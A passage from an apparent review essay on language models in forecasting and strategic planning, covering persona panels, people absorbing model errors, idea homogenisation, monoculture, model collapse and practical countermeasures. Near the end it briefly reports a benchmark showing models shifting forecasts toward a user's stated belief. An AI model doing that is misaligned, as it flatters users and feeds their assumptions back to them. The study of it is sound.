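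The personas also shared a misunderstanding. One question listed a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of the average payment, but in each of two panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When the researchers clarified the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median and the other's started close to it. Five people with those jobs might have misread it too, but a human panel is more likely to include someone who objects.

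Panels of this kind can still be accurate. Lorenz and Fritz had them predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and the two leading models' predictions correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the real success rates. Such a panel is useful as one well-informed estimate, but its spread is a poor guide to that estimate's uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first round and at differences between models. Even comparing models can fail to show how uncertain an estimate is. For the sea-level rise that melting ice sheets would cause by 2050 under strong warming, two models both gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

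Personas can add variety if someone supplies the views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) sorted people's survey answers into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona from the values in each. On the paper's scale, this raised the variety of opinion before discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human figure of 18.8. The discussions still didn't resemble human ones, because people mostly moved closer together on what to do, while the personas moved closer on which considerations mattered. Since the variety came from the survey, this method can represent disagreements that a planner already knows about but is less likely to find a new one.

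*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) compared Google's Gemini with a panel of senior sleep specialists on a questionnaire about insomnia. Gemini's ratings pointed the same way as the panel's on 95% of items, although its reasons lacked the specialists' practical experience. A quick approximation of expert consensus could be valuable for a clinical guideline, but someone trying to challenge an official future needs to hear from the specialist who disagrees.

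### Scenarios written by models

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used a persona panel for something close to scenario work. GPT-4o-mini played 5 or 15 experts with randomly chosen nationalities, education and experience, who discussed the future of generative AI over five rounds. The researchers ran the exercise 12 times. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic disparities in 11, and sustainability in three. Each discussion opened with geopolitics or economic disparities.

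The researchers wrote the first questions, so some of this repetition may come from those questions. Themes this broad also hide differences, since "geopolitics" could cover either a technological cold war or a treaty. Individual runs did produce unusual ideas. One proposed neutral "AI embassies", and another described "AI refugees" who move to countries with better technology. Someone looking for a surprising idea would do better to read all 12 runs than to rely on their shared themes.

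The panel was also mostly positive about generative AI and mentioned its risks only in passing. Lorenz and Fritz cite a similar 2024 finding by Mueller and colleagues that a model's ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were more favourable. An optimistic bias could easily reinforce an official future, since many organizations plan for growth. But human planners have this bias too, as Schwartz's three optimistic scenarios for Mexico showed.

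For a fair comparison, researchers could give planning teams and models the same briefing on a company and then remove any sign of who wrote each scenario. The company's managers would first list what they take for granted, and outsiders would check which of those assumptions each scenario contradicts. Both sides should submit the same number of scenarios, because a model can write hundreds and some will be unusual by chance. Counting scenarios would not be enough, because they can all share an assumption. A port could have twenty scenarios for 2031, for example, and container traffic could grow in all of them. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that in a trial with 305 MBA students, those who had a model's help came up with more strategic alternatives, but that count alone doesn't show whether the alternatives rested on different assumptions.

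## Whether people and organizations absorb the model's view

For a model to entrench a view, people have to consult it, move towards its answer and drop views they would otherwise have held. If a model writes twenty scenarios for a port and all of them assume growth, they won't entrench that assumption if the port's board never reads them. Someone who already agrees with the model may also become more confident, which is easy to miss because their opinion stays the same.

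A rough formula shows how much depends on the first two steps. If a share c of a group consults a model, and each of them moves a fraction w of the way from their own forecast to the model's, the group's average moves by about

c × w × (model's forecast − group's average)

Suppose board members put the chance that traffic will fall at between 10% and 50%, with an average of 30%, and the model's forecast is 10%. If half of them consult the model and move a fifth of the way toward its forecast, the average drops by only 2 points. If all of them consult it and move 60% of the way, the average drops to 18% and the range shrinks to between 10% and 26%, so nobody on the board still thinks a fall is as likely as not.

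Adoption figures are weak evidence for either number. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but that would include organizations that used it only for a customer service chatbot. In the same article, an opinion piece, a strategy director warns that shared models could give organizations shared blind spots. This is an argument, so the evidence has to come from studies of people who used a model.

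### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro, who measured the correlation between three models' errors, also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up those errors. The paper's second study covers 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, it compares the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with the crowd's first forecast after February 1, 2023.

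The crowd did tend to move in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences:

shift = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The estimate of b₁ was 0.061, so the crowd moved about 6% of the way towards the outcome. The estimate of b₂, the separate pull of the models, was 0.023, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

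This is weak evidence that there was no pull. The 95% interval for b₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073. b₂ corresponds to c × w in the formula above, so the upper part of the interval allows for a third of forecasters moving a fifth of the way towards the models. Even if the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough, but by the paper's own method that would raise the chance to only about 46%.

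The timing is a bigger problem. The later forecasts were made about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been consulting it regularly. The model forecasts that were supposed to have influenced them came from later models, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023. Metaculus also reports a median weighted towards recent forecasts, which a few model users would hardly change. So the study can't show whether forecasters follow models now.

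The third study tests whether people's mistakes came to resemble the models' by comparing how far, in percentage points, people and models each overstated the chance of "Yes" in five subject areas.

| Subject | Questions before / after | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
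| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the human and model columns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, so the resemblance did not grow. Spiro concludes that models inherited biases people already had, and that the danger is that a model will confirm a mistake that a disagreeing colleague might have corrected.

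That is plausible, but five subject areas are too few to support a firm conclusion. If technology is left out, the early correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. The later figure for health comes from six questions, so a single surprising outcome could move it by up to 17 points. The models' column also seems to pool questions from both periods, most of them early ones. If so, lucky or unlucky outcomes on the early questions affect both columns in the first comparison and make people and models look more alike than they were.

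Neither study measured how confident people were. If models mostly repeat mistakes people already make, they could mainly affect people's confidence and hardly change the crowd's average forecast.

### Individuals who improve and a crowd that may not

Choosing at random who gets a model can avoid many of these problems. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran such an experiment in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Each participant forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea, and had to consult an assistant at least once.

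Two groups used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without web access. The researchers instructed one group's model to follow the habits of superforecasters and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that was instructed not to forecast, so the experiment doesn't compare people who have a model with people who have none.

Lower scores in the table are better. The last two rows are the researchers' test of whether assistants harm the wisdom of the crowd.

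| Error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants reduced individual errors by about a quarter. The overconfident assistant helped as much as the good one, which is odd because its own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions. A question about the computing power of the bitcoin network explains part of this. Many participants guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The overconfident assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth.

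Without that question, the overconfident assistant still improved individual forecasts by about 30%, but it nearly doubled the error of the group's median. People forecasting without an assistant guess both too high and too low, so their mistakes partly cancel in the median. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high. An assistant like that can reduce wild guesses while pushing the whole group's forecasts in one direction.

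This pattern should worry critics most, because each user sees an improvement. But Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to drop the bitcoin question, and with all six questions included, the group using the overconfident assistant had the best median. They therefore draw no firm conclusion about crowds. Their description of the test is also ambiguous. If they took the median of people's errors rather than the error of the median forecast, the last two rows don't measure the crowd's accuracy.

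The superforecasting assistant did not harm the group on either version of the test. So the effect on a crowd may depend on how wrong the shared adviser is, and today's models are much better forecasters than GPT-4 Turbo was. The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment did not isolate why people improved. They may have thought harder because they had something to argue with, or they may have adopted the assistant's numbers, and only the latter would spread a model's view.

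### Better ideas that are more alike

Experiments on creative work show more clearly that people adopt a model's suggestions. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's help as more creative and enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits while the range of stories narrows.

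Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found much the same for brainstorming in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). They reanalysed ideas from earlier experiments in which some people used ChatGPT and others used a search engine or nothing. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users separately named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Nine people would hardly think of that name independently, so they must have taken it from ChatGPT.

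These experiments used models from around 2023, and no participant's reputation or budget depended on a toy. Managers have more reason to defend their beliefs about their own industry, as NASA's leaders did when they rejected the scenarios about commercial spaceflight. They may resist a model that contradicts the official future and welcome one that agrees with it, though none of these experiments tested this. If they do, models would entrench official futures more often than they dislodged them, even if their forecasts were unbiased.

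### Consultants who followed the model to the wrong answer

The experiment closest to real strategy work took place in 2023 but was not published in a journal until March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, whose bonuses could depend partly on how well they did. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in prompting it.

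About half of the consultants invented and marketed a new shoe. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 roughly a third higher, but these consultants' ideas were more alike. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports that the group's diversity of thought fell by 41% and attributes this to reliance on clichéd output.

The other half of the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the information they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

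| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time, minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the first row shows that some people dropped views they would otherwise have held. At least 14 in 100 consultants would have chosen the right brand on their own but chose a wrong one with GPT-4. Among those who also received the training, the figure was at least 24 in 100. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the training protected anyone.

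The second row matters just as much for an organization. The graders did not know the right answer, and they found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive. Even among wrong recommendations, the two AI groups scored about 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than the control group. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the wrong answers in the AI groups include some from consultants who would have been right without GPT-4 and who may simply write better. Bad analysis often reads badly, so a board that receives a well-written but wrong recommendation loses one of its usual warning signs. The port director's draft would win over doubters in the same way, although the model's own forecast was sound.

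The case is a single task, chosen because the model failed at it, so it can't show how often this happens. A 2026 model might well find the clue in the interviews. The wrong answer also came from misreading the evidence, not from a consensus in the industry. The experiment does establish that skilled people with a stake in the result can follow a model into an error they would otherwise have avoided. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, adds that the tool's persuasiveness makes its mistakes hard to spot.

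Longer use could have effects that don't show up in a task lasting under an hour. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theory, published in the Academy of Management Review, that managers who hand their thinking to AI will learn less from experience and become worse at anticipating what the future requires. If that is right, using AI could entrench an official future even if the model never produced arguments for it, because fewer managers would be able to question it. The paper develops the theory but doesn't test it. Testing it would require following similar teams with and without AI for years and periodically checking their judgement with the AI switched off.

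### When every firm buys the same good tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms can all end up worse off when they adopt the same tool, even if the tool is more accurate than anything they had before and each firm is right to adopt it.

An invented example shows how. Two logistics firms each want to buy one of three sites, and only one of the sites will ever make money. They choose in random order, and each takes the best site left on its own list. Each firm can rely on its own analyst, who works independently, or on a tool that gives both firms the same list. The tool is slightly better at putting the good site first:

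| Position of the good site | Own analyst | Shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use their analysts, the one that chooses first gets the good site half the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's analyst has a separate ranking, which places the good site above the remaining bad one 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). The probability that one of the two firms gets the good site is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%. If both use the tool, the second firm takes the next site on the same list, and the probability is 55% + 25%, or 80%.

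| Who uses the tool | Firm A gets the good site | Firm B gets the good site | Either firm gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.3% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| Only firm A | 44.4% | 39.6% | 84.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Firm A raises its chance from 41.3% to 44.4% by adopting the tool if Firm B hasn't. Once A has it, B raises its own chance from 39.6% to 40.0% by adopting it too. Both firms then have a lower chance than when they started, and neither can improve its chance by dropping the tool alone. This doesn't require the analysts to change their minds, because the firms have stopped consulting them.

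The general proof takes the same route:

1. With two equally accurate rankings, the firm that chooses second does better with an independent one than with a copy of its rival's.
2. A shared tool must therefore be somewhat more accurate than an analyst before a firm will use it when its rival already does.
3. At the point where that firm is indifferent, it earns the same as it would with an analyst against a rival with the tool. But it would rather face a rival with a mere analyst, so it earns less than if neither firm had the tool.
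4. If the tool is a tiny bit better still, both firms strictly prefer it, and both are still worse off.

The result assumes that only one firm can have each candidate or site, that every firm follows one ranking completely, and that the human judgements are independent of each other. Steps 1 and 3 also depend on the kind of errors in the rankings. They hold for one standard model of ranking errors, but in another, sharing a tool makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates where a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking.

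The harm also disappears when the tool is much better than the analysts. If it put the good site first 65% of the time and last 10% of the time, one of the two firms would get the site 90% of the time. Any harm that remains may be small. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared tool and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk.

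The result applies more to strategy than to forecasting, because companies compete for the same sites, acquisitions and gaps in the market. Using models from different suppliers would only partly help, since they often make the same mistakes and suggest the same ideas. However, the comparison with independent analysts may overstate how independent analysts are. Those who read the same trade press and went to the same business schools already think alike, much as if they shared a tool.

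### Models that learn from other models' text

People who absorb a model's view also write it down, and developers may train the next model on what they wrote. Even a small preference could then grow with each round of training.

Suppose that 20% of human articles about a port expect its traffic to fall. A model trained on them slightly favours the common view: its odds of writing a pessimistic article are the original odds raised to the power 1.5, so only 11% of its articles are pessimistic. If each later model learns only from the previous model's articles, the pessimistic share falls to 4% and then to under 1%. If half of each model's training text is still human, the share instead falls to 11%, 7% and 6% before settling at about 5%, a quarter of the original share.

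In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its previous version. Rare cases disappeared first, and later versions produced less and less varied text. This happens even without a preference for the common view, because a finite sample can miss rare cases by chance, and the next model can't learn cases missing from its training text. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every round greatly reduced the damage.

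Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's output replaces the earlier data. If the output is added to everything that came before, each round is a smaller share of the total, and the error from noise stays below

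1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its level in the first round. Their tests with small language models gave the same picture: performance got worse when they replaced the data and held up when they accumulated it.

This is a good reason not to expect future models to collapse into repeating one opinion, but it is less reassuring about the official future. The bound covers random noise, whereas the port example has a steady lean towards the common view, which human text limits but does not remove. Old human text also can't contain human views about new events. If analysts draft their reports on the 2031 container market with a model, the text they publish about that market already reflects the model's lean. Developers can still correct the error by training on what actually happened, but for a five-year forecast they have to wait five years to do so.

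A model's output can also influence later answers through news search, which is faster than retraining. For example, an analyst might use a model to draft an optimistic report on a port. A trade newspaper summarizes the report, and a bank quotes the newspaper. If the port's director asks a model to search the news the next morning, it finds three sources that agree, all based on the same draft. The studies of repeated training don't cover this feedback loop, and measuring it would be difficult because someone would have to trace which published forecasts began as a model's draft.

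## Using models in strategic planning

Foresight specialists, whose job is to question official views of the future, already use language models. In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 of these specialists from 55 countries, and two-thirds said they used AI in their work. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), these users most often used it to analyse trends (69%), develop scenarios (63%) and scan for early signs of change (60%).

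The users valued AI mainly for its speed. As a benefit, 39% mentioned saving time and only 12% mentioned new ideas. The most common complaint, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some specialists said, much as the critics do, that AI draws only on existing knowledge and so struggles to find improbable signals and possible disruptions. A quarter of respondents expected AI to pose a moderate or very high risk to good foresight within five years, while 65% thought the risk would depend on how people design and use it.

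These are opinions from members of three professional networks, and the survey didn't compare scenarios written with and without AI. The white paper recommends running different AI tools in parallel to check results, but these tools may make the same mistakes.

### Ghost scenarios

In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) use the term *ghost scenario* for something very like an official future. It is the set of unexamined assumptions about the outside world on which a strategy rests. Their example is the British rail network, whose engineers designed the track for air temperatures of up to 27°C and so in effect planned for one climate without calling it a forecast. In July 2022 the temperature passed 40°C, the rails reached 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains.

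Common planning tools can hide assumptions about the future. Lang and Ramírez point out that planners who list strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats usually take today's customers and regulations for granted, and that war games usually test rivals' moves in a single expected future.

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes two companies that used language models while challenging their ghost scenarios. One of them, the Finnish food company Fazer, began with questions such as what would happen if sales volume fell by more than 10%, but these were about Fazer itself and didn't stretch anyone's thinking. It then interviewed its senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they agreed the business held. These led to questions about the outside world, such as whether Fazer's raw materials could change. In one resulting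 scenario, climate change damaged the crops Fazer buys even after countermeasures. The team had previously treated climate mostly as a matter of cutting emissions.

Unum, a British insurer, found that its executives largely expected current trends to continue. Its strategy team gave workshop groups cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would displace workers. Each group then worked out a chain of events leading to 2040, ten years beyond the strategy's horizon.

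The models had a supporting role. Unum asked one to argue for and against an assumption and to link to its sources, which staff then read. Fazer and Unum both used models to turn workshop notes into stories about the future, and Unum also made short videos. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce these stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum.

People at both companies identified the assumptions and did most of the contradicting, so these cases can't show that a model would have done either unprompted. The cases also had no comparison group, and two of the four authors work for the companies. The polished videos helped executives discuss the scenarios, but a vivid video may also make a scenario seem more likely without adding evidence. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, consultants using a model produced more persuasive work even when they were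 wrong.

### A forecast and a scenario do different jobs

A budget forecast should describe what will probably happen. If the consensus is the best available estimate of next year's container traffic, a port should use it in its budget, and a model that repeats it is adequate for the task. The port can later measure the forecast's accuracy against actual traffic.

Planners use scenarios to test plans. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria for a scenario. It should be plausible (meaning only that it could happen), internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organization expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than vary one base case.

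A useful scenario is nearly always improbable. Suppose a scenario consists of five events, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened. The probability of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Each extra event can give planners something more specific to prepare for, but it also makes the scenario less likely. Choosing scenarios by probability therefore favours vague ones that resemble the present.

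One badly worded prompt can produce both a poor forecast and a poor set of scenarios. If the director of a port that is planning a new terminal asks a model for "the three most likely scenarios for container traffic in 2031, with probabilities", the model might answer that traffic will grow by 2% a year (50%), 4% (30%) or 1% (20%). This forecast leaves no chance of a fall in traffic, because the three probabilities add up to 100%. The scenarios are a poor test of the plan, because the new terminal would be busy in all three. The finance office may still use the 2% figure in its budget, and the board may believe that it has tested the terminal against three different futures.

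The director should first ask the model for percentile forecasts of traffic in 2031. In a separate request, the director should state the assumption that traffic will grow, then ask for several different chains of events, without probabilities, that would leave the terminal half empty.

Polyscene, a planning program rather than a language model, lists every outcome that a given set of rules can produce within a limited number of events, without ranking them by likelihood. Starting from relations between six countries in January 2021, with up to five events, it produced scenarios in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Those five included all three pairs that actually went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time.

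But the researchers wrote the rules after those wars had started, so hindsight may have helped. Even an exhaustive search can also only find futures that its rules allow. In a second test, the program's scenarios for the Suez Canal included the March 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

### The case for cheap alternatives

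The strongest argument for using models in scenario work is that, without them, a planning team would realistically have only a few scenarios written by colleagues who think alike, or none at all. A model can produce twenty more in an afternoon. Most may be dull, but one that challenges an assumption the team shares could make it worth reading the rest.

*Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes a pilot of this kind run by an Australian state government. According to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a promotional article from the Queensland University of Technology, the project produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four and cut costs by about 60%. The figures come from the project's own researchers, and twice as many scenarios may not challenge twice as many assumptions.

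A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea that models widen the search. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with strategy experience listed the pros and cons of two start-ups and picked the one they thought would succeed. When there was no time limit, people with a chatbot covered an average of 9.4 categories of consideration across the two start-ups, compared with 4.1 for people without one. Matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs and imitation by rivals, made up 42% of the chatbot group's points, compared with 17% for the other group. The chatbot group's lists also differed more from the average participant's list.

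But the researchers had told the chatbot to cover the same ten categories that they later counted, so much of the extra breadth came from their instructions. Their measure of distance from the crowd also can't rule out that the chatbot's users gave similar answers. If two people copied all ten categories from the chatbot, their lists would match each other but be far from the average list.

The wider search didn't clearly improve the decision. Of the chatbot's users, 66% picked the successful start-up, compared with 62% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's users also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists. The experiment used only one pair of start-ups, so it can't show whether a wider search would help with other decisions.

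The similarity of a model's suggestions may be a bigger problem than their quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that customers were, on average, more willing to buy AI-generated product ideas than human ones. Rewriting the human ideas in an AI's style made no meaningful difference, so the AI's advantage wasn't just better wording. However, the AI's ideas were more similar to one another than the human ideas were.

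How much this similarity matters depends on the number of scenarios and the chance that each exposes the assumption that will make the plan fail. If four human scenarios each have an independent 10% chance of exposing it, there is a 34% chance that at least one does. Twenty model scenarios with a 3% chance each would do better, at 46%, if they were independent. If they were so alike that they were equivalent to only five independent ones, the figure would be 14%. They would still be worth adding to the human scenarios, because the two sets together would have a 44% chance. But the team would benefit only if it read all the scenarios and noticed the one that exposed the assumption.

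### Write things down before asking

No study described here has tested whether any of the following countermeasures reduces entrenchment in a real organization. Indirect evidence supports some of them, and several take so little effort that they are worth trying anyway.

The first is to write down the official future before using a model. A team can then check each new scenario against the written list. The evidence for this is case reports such as Fazer's. The exercise mostly takes managers' time, and Fazer's workshop alone took 20 senior people two days each. A model could extract assumptions from strategy documents much faster, but would probably miss those that everyone took too much for granted to write down.

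People should also record their own forecasts before they see the model's. This preserves the range of views in the group and may weaken the influence of whichever figure comes first. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products using an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary influenced them more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence whichever came first. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. The order effect supports showing the model's answer late, but judging a product such as a dog leash involves much lower stakes than a board's decisions.

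People who write their own forecast first can still discount it heavily after seeing AI advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities for a fictional city, then revised their forecasts after seeing advice. When the advice came from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. Everyone wrote a forecast first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

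An organization can avoid relying on people's revised views by averaging their first forecasts and deciding for itself how much weight to give the model's forecast. This takes a few minutes per person, and the result will be somewhat less accurate if the model was right and the organization gave it too little weight.

### Keep the plan and the price out of the first prompt

A model may shift its forecast toward what it knows its user hopes for. *CheatBench* (2026) tests for this by adding the user's own belief to questions such as whether regulators will approve by 2040 a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease. The researchers chose seven forecasts that had moved in both directions in an earlier screening, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

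Leaving out the market price is meant to stop the model from copying it. It also makes forecasts less accurate, because including the price improved nearly all of ForecastBench's simple runs. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no measurable gain from showing models the human crowd's forecast, but it tested whether models revised their forecasts in the right direction after news, which is a different skill.

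A model that isn't shown the market price should still be able to search the news. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live markets with prices hidden, and it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.100 with a news search and 0.361 without one. The market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to distinguish that from the system's 0.100.

The planner can ask the model twice, first without the price and then with it, and keep both answers. The plan is harder to leave out because it may affect the outcome. If a new terminal would attract traffic, the director should ask for one forecast with the terminal and one without, and not reveal which option the port prefers. This neutral wording has not been tested as a way to remove the bias in planning questions.

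### Vary the evidence as well as the model

Three models given the same trade newspaper will probably miss the same things. Giving them different evidence should make their mistakes less alike. A port, for example, could give one model its customs records, another its notes from talks with shipping lines, and a third the local news from its customers' home countries.

Alur and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They gave a supervising model ten forecasts for the same question and tried several ways of combining them.

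| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor rereads the forecasts and writes a new one | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for news to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The supervisor beat the simple average only when it could look for new evidence, and the margin was small. The study didn't test whether giving each forecaster different evidence from the start works better than adding another model. Gathering different evidence for each forecaster takes work, and each forecast may be less accurate on its own because the model has seen only part of the evidence.

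### Ask what would break the trend

Good human forecasters look for evidence against their own view, and *Programming Prescience* reports that bot builders have tried to copy habits like this with mixed success. A planner can ask a model to list conditions that would end a trend, but the list may not affect the forecast. Claude, for example, mentioned currency reform in Brazil and still projected hyperinflation.

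It is safer to ask for a separate forecast under each condition and combine them:

forecast = p × (forecast if the trend breaks) + (1 − p) × (forecast if it continues)

If there is a 25% chance that the port's largest customer leaves, and expected traffic is 70 units if it does and 110 if it doesn't, the combined forecast is 100. A model that mentioned this risk but didn't include it in the calculation might still have forecast 110. The port should also keep the two separate figures, because the average doesn't show that traffic could be around 70.

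This exact method is untested, although models did respond well when researchers told them that a vaccination campaign was coming. Its main drawback is false alarms. Models tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events when someone names them, so a long list of possible breaks could make every plan look hopeless.

### Score the disagreements

When a manager and a model agree, the outcome can't show which of them deserves more trust, so a planning team should record the cases where they disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, offers three useful measures: how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was correct, how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, and how often their final answer was right after an initial disagreement.

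A firm that uses only the first measure may conclude that its managers should defer to the model more, even though they already defer too much when the model is wrong. For probability forecasts, the firm can compare Brier scores instead.

The mechanism is sound but slow. If the model is right in 60% of yes-or-no disagreements, the firm needs about 190 of them for an 80% chance of showing that the model is better than the managers. At 70%, about 50 are enough. Few planning teams settle that many questions in a year. No one has tested whether managers who keep such a record make better strategic decisions.

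### Correcting a range, then looking outside it

A hypothetical firm rents out refrigerated warehouse space and regularly asks a model how many pallets a site will hold a year from now. It has 40 forecasts with known outcomes. If the 75th percentile forecasts were well calibrated, about 10 outcomes should have exceeded them, but 18 did. With 40 independent cases, chance would produce 18 or more only about once in 200 tries.

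The firm first checks the median forecasts. Outcomes exceeded 23 of the 40 medians, close to the expected 20, so the central estimates seem about right and the range doesn't extend far enough above them. If outcomes had exceeded 32 of the medians, the firm would have needed to raise the whole forecast.

To correct the upper end, it calculates a ratio for each past case:

(outcome − median forecast) / (75th percentile forecast − median forecast)

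A ratio above 1 means the outcome exceeded the 75th percentile forecast, so 18 of the ratios are above 1. The firm sorts all 40 ratios and takes the tenth largest, 1.8. If the next case is like the past ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of 41 places in the sorted list. Ten of those places are above the tenth largest ratio, so the chance of exceeding 1.8 is 10/41, or 24%.

This year the model's median is 10,000 pallets and its 75th percentile forecast is 11,000. The corrected 75th percentile is

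10,000 + 1.8 × 1,000 = 11,800

That correction is quite uncertain. Outcomes exceeded the original forecasts in 18 of 40 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 60% (a 95% interval). The right multiplier should lie between the 16th-largest and fifth-largest ratios, with about 96% confidence. If those are 1.1 and 2.9, the corrected figure could reasonably be anywhere from 11,100 to 12,900.

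The cases may not be independent, either. If they come from ten sites over four years, one boom year could explain many of the misses. With a correlation of 0.3 between sites in the same year, the 40 cases are worth only about 11 independent ones:

40 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 11

The interval for the true rate then widens to roughly 21% to 72%, which includes the correct 25%. The firm might sensibly go only halfway, to 11,400, and keep scoring.

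It should also hesitate to apply the same correction to other kinds of forecast. Alur and colleagues compared ways of correcting their system's overcautious probabilities. A formula fitted on questions from the same set lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071, but one fitted on a different set lowered it only to 0.1104. Their finished system uses a fixed correction from earlier research. A new model would also need its own track record, and rerunning the old cases could overstate its accuracy because its training data may include the outcomes.

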